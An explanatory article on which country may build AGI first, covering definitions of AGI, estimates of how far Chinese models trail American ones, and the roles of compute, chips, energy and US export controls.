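# Which country will build artificial general intelligence first, and how secrecy affects who benefits

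## What is the race to AGI, and who would count as a Western or non-Western winner?

The race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the competition among companies, and among their host countries, to be the first to build AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. The United States and China lead the race. Private firms, including OpenAI in San Francisco, Google DeepMind in London and California, and DeepSeek in Hangzhou, do most of the development. Governments follow the work closely because some strategists expect that the first country to reach AGI will gain a large economic and military advantage.

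*Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues on a 2018 meeting about AGI and the great powers, describes an AGI race as a situation in which parties compete, or feel driven, to develop and deploy AGI first because that would give them a strategic advantage. This description doesn't specify what counts as AGI or how anyone would know that a party had built it. Both questions became pressing on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI "I think we're there", as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

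### The terms

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 article about military technologies, according to *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can do industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI by economic work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher bar by comparing AGI with the most competent humans. Other definitions are based on results instead of abilities. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists two of these, $100 billion in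 profits and 10% annual growth in the world economy.

The choice of definition affects when AGI counts as built. A system that matched skilled people at most cognitive tasks would meet a definition based on ability on the day its training ended, but it might take years to affect world economic growth, if it ever did.

There is also no agreed test for AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, the same model scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize, the organisation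 behind the test, cautions that even a perfect score does not prove that a system is AGI.

*Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. An example would be a system that outperformed the leading specialists in every science, in law and in military planning. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice.

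A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but stopped being one long ago. GPT-6 Astra was one in the autumn of 2026.

*Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), summarising an interview with Brockman for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation. It was the company's first training run on that scale.

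*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few hard drives, and a thief who copies them gets the result of the whole training run.

The developer of a *closed model*, such as OpenAI's Astra, keeps the weights private, and others can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weight model*, such as R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. A firm in Brazil can run R1 on its own machines without asking DeepSeek, but it can use Astra only as long as OpenAI is willing to supply it.

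### How the question arose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question its modern form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that AI might go from human level to far beyond it so quickly that the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to dominate all rivals.

In July 2017 China's State Council issued a national plan for AI. *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), DigiChina's translation, refers to building a "first-mover advantage" and sets a timetable under which China would match the world's best by 2020, be ahead in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. It also acknowledges that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

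The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, considered the great powers the following year. At its 2017 meeting, 72% of survey respondents had asked for a session on coordination, especially among the strongest states. Duettmann and colleagues thought afterwards that an AGI race could be harder to manage than the nuclear and space races. Companies pursue AGI for profit, while few people want the results of a nuclear attack. Satellites can identify an enrichment plant or a launch site, but a dangerous AI project looks much like a harmless one. The group acknowledged that their mostly Western backgrounds limited their view. Some of their expectations now look mistaken. They expected AI development to become cheaper and open to more actors, which is hard to reconcile with a training run on 100,000 GPUs, and they expected Congress and the White House largely to ignore the subject.

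In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who collect these statements, doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence and warn that the United States could provoke such a race.

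### What it means to be first

A country can be first to train an AGI, first to know that it has one, or first to put one to use. A different country could be first in each case.

Training ends when a run produces finished weights, and outsiders may see nothing of it. Within days of Brockman's statement, OpenAI presented a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society relays OpenAI's account that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. The strongest model customers could buy was therefore weaker than OpenAI's strongest internal model. Ranking countries by their released models leaves out any stronger models that companies have not released.

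An AGI is hard to recognise, even for its maker. Brockman had as much access to the evidence as anyone, but in the interview that Bu summarises, he said only that the model before Astra, Astra or the one after it would cross most people's threshold. At the press briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

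For several years, a great deal of money depended on how to tell whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, provided that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once it did, so the two companies needed a test. According to Willison's account, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies replaced this test with a panel of independent experts, who would verify any declaration that OpenAI made. In April 2026 they agreed on new payment terms that did not depend on the technology's progress, and Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied. The companies may have had commercial reasons for dropping it, but they went through two tests in three years despite having lawyers, engineers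 and access to the models. A rival government trying to judge from outside has much less information.

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argue that AGI would not automatically give a state more power. The state would have to find valuable tasks that the system could do more cheaply than the alternatives. Jan Krikke, in an opinion piece for Asia Times, goes further and rejects the idea of a race. Nobody owns electricity, Krikke writes, and the gains went to the countries that built it into their factories and cities. The comparison fits a technology that spreads freely better than one whose developer decides who gets which abilities. For example, Constantin reports that OpenAI supplied Astra first to business users in a special programme and blocked its most advanced hacking abilities in every version it planned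 to sell.

Even if everyone agreed on which kind of "first" mattered, AGI might not arrive at a single moment. AI systems might match skilled people in mathematics one year, in software the next and in running a laboratory three years after that, with an American company ahead in some fields and a Chinese one in others. Each side could then name a date on which it had won. Astra's scores are already uneven in this way, near the maximum in mathematics but under half on automation. A company could also reach the threshold and keep it secret, and other countries would then learn of it from its effects, or much later.

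CNAS divides the future into four phases: both superpowers are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. Its analysts add that the phases might blur together if AGI's arrival is gradual and can't be observed. Brockman expects people to settle the date in hindsight, and said that a couple of years on, the moment will seem to have been "about this time". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* includes his remarks alongside warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores owe much to heavy tuning of the prompts. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers by experts who disagree over whether the uncertain period before AGI or the race itself is the greater threat.

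However, one country can be ahead of another even if the race has no finishing line. If one country's best model reaches a given level of ability in March and another's reaches it in October, the first country leads by seven months, whether or not either model counts as AGI.

### Why states matter in a race between companies

Companies employ the researchers and train the models, but they depend on things that governments control.

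Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's most advanced chips. China claims Taiwan as its territory. Governments use export controls to decide which companies may buy these chips. Export controls are legal limits on supplying goods, software or access to foreign persons or countries.

Energy needs tie an AI company to the place where it runs its chips, because public authorities there approve the power stations and grid connections. An AI chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws roughly a kilowatt or more, so 100,000 of them need at least 100 megawatts, as much as a small city.

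Governments can also regulate the models themselves, though they have done so unevenly. OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government before release, and Brockman said officials asked for no changes. Constantin points out that this review is voluntary, and that the European Commission has the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market. The US government could also use stronger measures, such as export controls.

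Finally, a state may decide who gets access to a model, or try to take one. CNAS advises the United States to keep its resources and technology from helping Chinese AI development, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first. This advice makes sense only if a company's success counts as its country's success.

That equation is only roughly true. Duettmann and colleagues warn that Western observers tend to mistake China's many agencies and firms, which have different aims, for a single government effort. American companies also have their own interests, and their shareholders live all over the world.

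### Who counts as Western

"Western" here means the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the European democracies, Australia and New Zealand. China and Russia are clearly non-Western. Most AGI projects in 2017 would have counted as Western. A survey that year by Seth Baum, which Duettmann and colleagues summarise, found 45 projects, just over half of them in the United States and almost all in the United States or an allied country. Even then, national labels described the projects only loosely, because many of the 45 shared staff or worked together, and each of the few in China or Russia had strong ties to Western organisations or to international academia.

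Company structures have since made them looser. Google DeepMind began in London, has had an American owner since 2014 and recruits worldwide, but Britain and the United States are both Western. OpenAI is harder to classify. When it announced Stargate, its data-centre venture, in January 2025, the first funders included SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. Four months later, OpenAI and its partners announced a large computing campus in Abu Dhabi. If OpenAI ran the first AGI there, on chips from a Taiwanese factory and with engineers from thirty countries, American courts could give orders to the company, while the Emirati authorities could cut the power. Investors in Tokyo and Abu Dhabi would take part of the profit, and the engineers could take what they knew to their next employer.

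The most workable rule is to assign a system to the state that can legally compel whoever holds its weights. The imagined AGI is American under this rule. The rule identifies who can give orders, which is what matters most for military use and secrecy, but it is a poor guide to who gets the money.

The division between Western and non-Western also fits Japan and South Korea poorly. Both are rich democracies and military allies of the United States, and South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory that AI chips require. An AGI built in Seoul would be non-Western by geography but would raise few of the fears that American strategists have about one built in Beijing. People who ask whether the West will win often mean the American alliance system or democracies in general, and both include Japan and South Korea.

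The Gulf states fit neither meaning. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are monarchies that rely on American security and chips but also trade heavily with China. They finance and host other countries' AI and build some of their own, including Falcon, an open-weight model that a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023. If a developer anywhere published an AGI's weights in the same way, the legal rule would stop working within days, because every country with enough compute could run its own copy.

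## How far are Chinese models behind American ones?

The most careful measurements by the spring of 2026 put the best Chinese models about seven or eight months behind the best American ones. Other estimates from that year range from two to twelve months. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, puts the gap at two to three months in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A CNAS report, presented in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), puts it at three to twelve. The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests, and partly because some measure the lead in months and others in points, percentages or votes.

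### How test scores become months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers. Each benchmark covers only one kind of work, so testers who want to compare countries first have to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. Several testers use item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. When pupils sit different papers, one who scores 60% on a hard paper may be better than one who scores 80% on an easy paper, and nobody knows in advance which papers are hard. Item response theory estimates every pupil's ability and every question's difficulty together, from all their right and wrong answers. Testers apply it to AI by treating the models as pupils and the benchmark tasks as questions.

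In the simplest version, model i has an ability θᵢ and task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and at two units above, 88%. The formula uses only the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (δ), so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in Celsius.

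The second step converts a distance on this scale into time. The tester takes the follower's best score today and counts back to the date the leader passed it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated how many months Chinese models lagged behind American ones for every day since early 2023. It uses its own Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point of each other. Every model at the frontier during this period was American. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

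For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max came out on 24 September 2025 and scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 146.8 in mid-April, which put China a little over five months behind. No better Chinese model appeared that autumn, so the gap grew by a day each day and passed seven months in November. Measured this way, the gap grows steadily between strong Chinese releases and drops suddenly with each one, so an estimate depends a good deal on the week it is made.

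The estimated gap also depends on small errors in the scores. Epoch AI first scored DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, at 144.6 points. It later revised the score to 146.5, which is within a point of o3's revised score. Under the same rule, that two-point revision would cut the gap on the day of release from more than seven months to about four.

The later table comes from Epoch's comparison of open-weight and closed models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the leading American ones closed, so the result is a fair guide to the gap between the countries. Epoch recalculated its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of them. By this generous rule, open models were four months behind on average. When Epoch required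 the open model's own score to be higher, the average rose to six months. Much of the difference between the four months of 2026 and the earlier seven could come from the change of rule, so the two figures do not show that China nearly halved the gap.

### The American government's measurement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US Department of Commerce (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar figure with its own tests. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model and the most capable Chinese one it had tested. The model's performance was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. CAISI fitted the formula above to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, scaled so that an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means DeepSeek V4 would solve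 about 7% of the tasks on which GPT-5.5 has an even chance.

The average conceals large differences between subjects. On the nine benchmarks that DeepSeek V4 took, CAISI found these success rates:

| Subject | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (private) | 78% | 44% |
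| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 was never more than six points behind in science and mathematics, but it fell far behind on three tests, in cybersecurity, abstract reasoning and one kind of programming. CAISI gives the five subjects equal weight, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had only one test each, so those two tests count for about as much as the five in science and mathematics together. Weighting every test equally would have produced a smaller gap.

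On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, V4 was about as good as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then two months old. That put V4 two months behind, compared with eight months on the other set of tests.

There are reasons to be wary of CAISI's set of benchmarks. Outsiders can't inspect the private tasks, and CAISI had not yet described PortBench in detail when it published the result. CAISI is also part of a government that wants American companies to stay ahead. However, it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't have picked them because they made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

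Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, also found an American model ahead that month. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a score of 60 on the company's Intelligence Index and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 52. Two other Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, scored 54. CAISI may therefore have tested a model slightly weaker than China's best, and the national gap may have been a little under eight months.

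CAISI's cost comparison is weaker evidence than its capability scores. It compared DeepSeek V4 with only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, after excluding those that cost much more per token (the small chunk of text by which developers charge) or did much worse on public tests. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above. CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the cost of failed attempts. It also excluded PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, two of the tests on which DeepSeek had the most trouble. And since GPT-5.4 mini was the closest competitor on price, the result is little help in estimating how much a customer would save by giving up GPT-5.5.

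### What users prefer

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". It compares them by their scores on Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464.

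Arena's scale works like the ratings of chess players. A lead of 39 points gives the expected share of votes for the American model as

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

People would therefore prefer the American model to the Chinese one in about 56% of direct comparisons. That lead is small enough that a user who tried both models for an afternoon might not notice it.

China Daily reports the same lead as 2.7%, which is 39 points divided by a score of 1,464. This percentage has no useful meaning because the zero point of a chess-style rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the lead would fall to 1.6% even though users' votes had not changed.

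The votes are also a poor test of the abilities that matter most for AGI. Any good model can handle many of the requests on such a site. When both answers are correct, people choose by clarity, tone or length, so a model gets no credit for being able to work alone for a day on a hard engineering problem. Voters may also miss mistakes on subjects they don't know well. Arena measures how pleasant and useful a model is in ordinary conversation, and the two countries' models were close by that measure.

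### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, persuaded many people that the American lead was nearly over. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) described it as by far the largest open-weight model. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. It also came third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

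The reaction was strong. Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026), in the South China Morning Post, described American AI policy as "at a crucial crossroads". ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) compared the sharp market movement with the one after DeepSeek's 2025 breakthrough. However, the 6% in its headline was a June figure, from before Kimi K3, and reflected the success of GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company, Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai).

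The first government results came out on 23 July, one week after the announcement. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, reports tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. It completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best American models. On a separate benchmark of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of attack, which the leading models reached in about 20 tasks.

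These are large differences, though the two institutes called the assessment preliminary and ran only a small selection of tests. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to see their full ability, so the comparison is with versions that ordinary customers can't buy. The assessment covers a single subject, the one in which DeepSeek V4 had done worst in April, so it doesn't contradict Kimi K3's good results in other fields. But it shows that a model can rank third on a general index and still be far behind in a skill that governments care about a great deal.

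Kimi K3 still improved quickly on earlier Chinese models. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at cyberattacks a month earlier, had reached step 11 on the same network.

### The figures from October to December 2026

In early October 2026, Chinese media reported that the gap between Chinese and American models had shrunk to about 3%, the lowest on record. But by December they were reporting that every Chinese model had dropped out of the world's top ten.

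The 3% figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the American news company Bloomberg, which put the gap at 15% at the start of the year, 9% in May and 6% in June. ifeng's *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) gives the underlying scores. On LiveBench, a public ranking that covers questions, puzzles and other tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 points and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The 2.3-point difference is just under 3% of the higher score.

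The gap looks small partly because both models scored close to the maximum. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 of the 100 possible points, about 14% more than the 16.6 lost by Anthropic's. Neither that percentage nor the gap in scores can be converted into months without knowing how earlier American models scored on the same test. Robert Lea, the analyst who compared the scores, warned that such rankings keep changing. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

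Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its Intelligence Index. It replaced or updated several of the tests, and 60% of the index now came from tests with private questions or withheld answers. With the change, the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model behind the 3% figure, scored only 32, according to Yang Liang's (杨亮, 2026) *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Within one month, DeepSeek's model had 97% of the leader's score on one index and 55% on another.

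The gap on the new index then widened. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), published on 8 December, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first with 65 points and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, twelfth with 47, a score confirmed by Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the first ten places. Huxiu compares the 18-point gap with one of only 4 points in January, but the January figure comes from the older version of the index, which had easier and more public tests. A fairer comparison is with late October, when the tests were the same and the gap was 12 points. In the six weeks between, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

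The gap in points can grow while the gap in months stays the same, if the leader speeds up and the follower still reaches each level half a year later. In the December scores, MiniMax-M4, released on 3 December, got 47 on the new index, compared with 57 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. MiniMax-M4 was therefore at least three months behind, and probably more, because some American model is likely to have passed 47 before Astra did.

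The largest recent estimate given in months is from *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), a news analysis for the technology site Tom's Hardware. It warns that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months" because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Nine months is an upper limit on a possible gap, not a new measurement showing that the gap has grown by a month since CAISI's test. Epoch's average of seven months already included periods when the gap was longer than nine.

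The autumn figures suggest that the American lead on difficult, private tests was large in October and had grown by December, at least in points. No published estimate from those months measures the delay as carefully as Epoch and CAISI did in the spring.

### Why the measures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the tests are public or private. Developers can train a model on tasks similar to those in a public benchmark, or adjust it until the score goes up, and the questions can end up in the training data. Epoch notes evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and thinks it plausible that open-weight developers work harder at raising public scores. CAISI's results on two programming tests fit this explanation. DeepSeek V4 was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 34 behind on the private one.

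Those two results aren't proof, because the tests also involve different work. SWE-Bench Verified asks a model to fix problems in existing software, while PortBench asks it to rewrite a whole tool in another programming language. The new Artificial Analysis index has the same problem. Huxiu reports that the share of private material rose from 45% to 60%, and that four complex tasks for AI agents, which have to carry out many steps on their own, now make up 55% of the total. Chinese models may have lost ground because their developers had prepared for the old questions, or because the models are weaker at long independent work. A test with public and private versions, containing tasks of the same kind and difficulty, could separate the two explanations.

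If the second one is correct, the longer estimates are the better guide to AGI. An AGI would have to carry out long pieces of work, and short exam questions are a poor measure of that ability. On the new index's test of independent scientific research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, describes the same weakness in China Daily, calling Chinese models broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and in using tools.

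The subject tested can even change which country's model scores higher. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model got 93.1% on a mathematics competition, slightly more than GPT-5's 91.8%. On a cybersecurity benchmark, it got 40% and GPT-5 got 73.5%. A tester who looked only at mathematics would have concluded that China had caught up. Similarly, in October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on a difficult new programming test and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%, although Google's model was far ahead on the index as a whole. The simplest form of item response theory gives each model a single ability score, so it averages over differences like these.

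Cost matters too, because most models do better when they can work longer on a problem. CAISI gave every model the same token budget on its agent tests, which measures what each can do with similar effort. Artificial Analysis usually reports a model's score at its highest setting, regardless of cost. A customer with a fixed amount of money might rank the models differently again. Comparing models on price favoured Chinese developers for a long time, but in Huxiu's December figures, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08 per task, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01.

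None of these measurements covers unreleased models, such as the internal one behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Epoch lists a mathematics system that Google DeepMind had described but not released, but has no score for it. Epoch also warns that its estimate may be too low because leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The true gap, between the best models inside American and Chinese companies, could be longer or shorter than the published figures, depending on which side is holding back more.

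## What decides which country gets there first?

The largest American advantage over China is computing power. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, and Chinese factories are unlikely to close that gap before 2030. China has enough electricity and researchers, and new methods spread quickly between the two countries, which helps explain why Chinese models are months rather than years behind American ones.

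### Compute and chips

Researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's total has grown 3.3-fold a year, to 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

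China's share of AI compute is even smaller when counted by owner instead of location. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute and Google alone owned about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese share, which excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, had fallen over time.

A country with little compute overall could still train a leading model by giving most of it to one project. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains China's competitive models this way. China's shortage of compute instead limits how many of its companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many customers they can serve. Concentrating compute may no longer be enough as training runs grow. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has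 only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China's ability to catch up depends heavily on Huawei, which designs the country's leading AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so Huawei's expected output has the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

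Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's AI chip output. A leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch estimates that Chinese firms can supply enough HBM for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips. The rest of those chips use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, or a slower kind of memory. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

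As Chinese memory production grows, the weakness of China's processors will matter more. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures them, fits about half as many transistors into the same area as its Taiwanese rival, TSMC. SMIC can't buy the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and Epoch doesn't expect China to produce its own machines until after 2030.

Software is a further problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. However, China has other chip suppliers besides Huawei. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that one of them, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

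### Electricity and money

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds new capacity much faster. If each of Huawei's 1.5 million chips drew two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, running them all continuously would take three gigawatts, or about 0.3% of China's average output. Plentiful power also lets Chinese companies make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, though Chan notes that such systems are less energy-efficient than American ones.

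Electricity is a tighter limit in the United States than in China, and a large American data centre can wait years for a grid connection. These delays could slow American growth, but they help China little while it lacks the chips to use its spare power.

American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, by Chan's figures, while Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in three years. *US vs China*, a web page that reproduces Stanford HAI's data, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. That comparison leaves out state money, which matters more in China, where the government has set up a $138 billion venture fund with robotics among its main targets.

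Revenue is similarly unequal. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. More money would help Chinese start-ups, but it wouldn't by itself get them the chips that American law keeps from them. American companies may also reach a financial limit. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that building even faster would require dramatic economic changes.

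### Researchers, data and algorithms

Neither country has an obvious shortage of researchers. Chan reports that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Many Chinese researchers work for American companies, so this figure overstates the workforce inside China. But JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) lists a "deep bench" of AI engineers among China's strengths. If AI systems take over more of the research, the number of researchers will matter less and compute will matter more.

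Data doesn't clearly favour either country. Developers in both can train on the public internet, and Stanford HAI finds that synthetic data, which AI models generate, still can't replace real data in the first stage of training. Selecting data carefully can help a lot, though. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, but its developers got comparable results on several benchmarks by removing duplicates and choosing better material.

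*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that China gains from giving its models away, because wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. The benefit is limited because companies can run Qwen on their own machines without sending Alibaba their conversations. Alibaba learns mainly from what outside developers choose to publish.

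Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an Epoch estimate that efficiency doubles every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Chinese developers have worked hard on efficiency because they have fewer chips. Many of their models use only some parameters for each piece of text. DeepSeek's "sparse attention" reduces the computation needed to relate each word to the words before it, and other developers store their models' weights with fewer digits.

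American and Chinese companies work on the same kinds of techniques, and published methods are easy to copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that most advances in one country soon reach the other. Algorithms therefore help the trailing country stay close but are less likely to give either country a lasting lead.

### What the export controls cover

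In October 2022, the United States began requiring a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and officials normally refused to grant one. It also restricted the sale of advanced chipmaking tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. The US government restricted that too in April 2025, but agreed to allow sales again in July.

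President Trump went further in December 2025 and allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Since 15 January 2026, officials have judged applications for chips of this class case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions including independent testing in the United States and checks on who uses the chips. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) also caps sales of each product to China at half the quantity shipped to American users. The US government takes 25% of the revenue. Nvidia's newer, stronger chips remain off limits, as do EUV machines.

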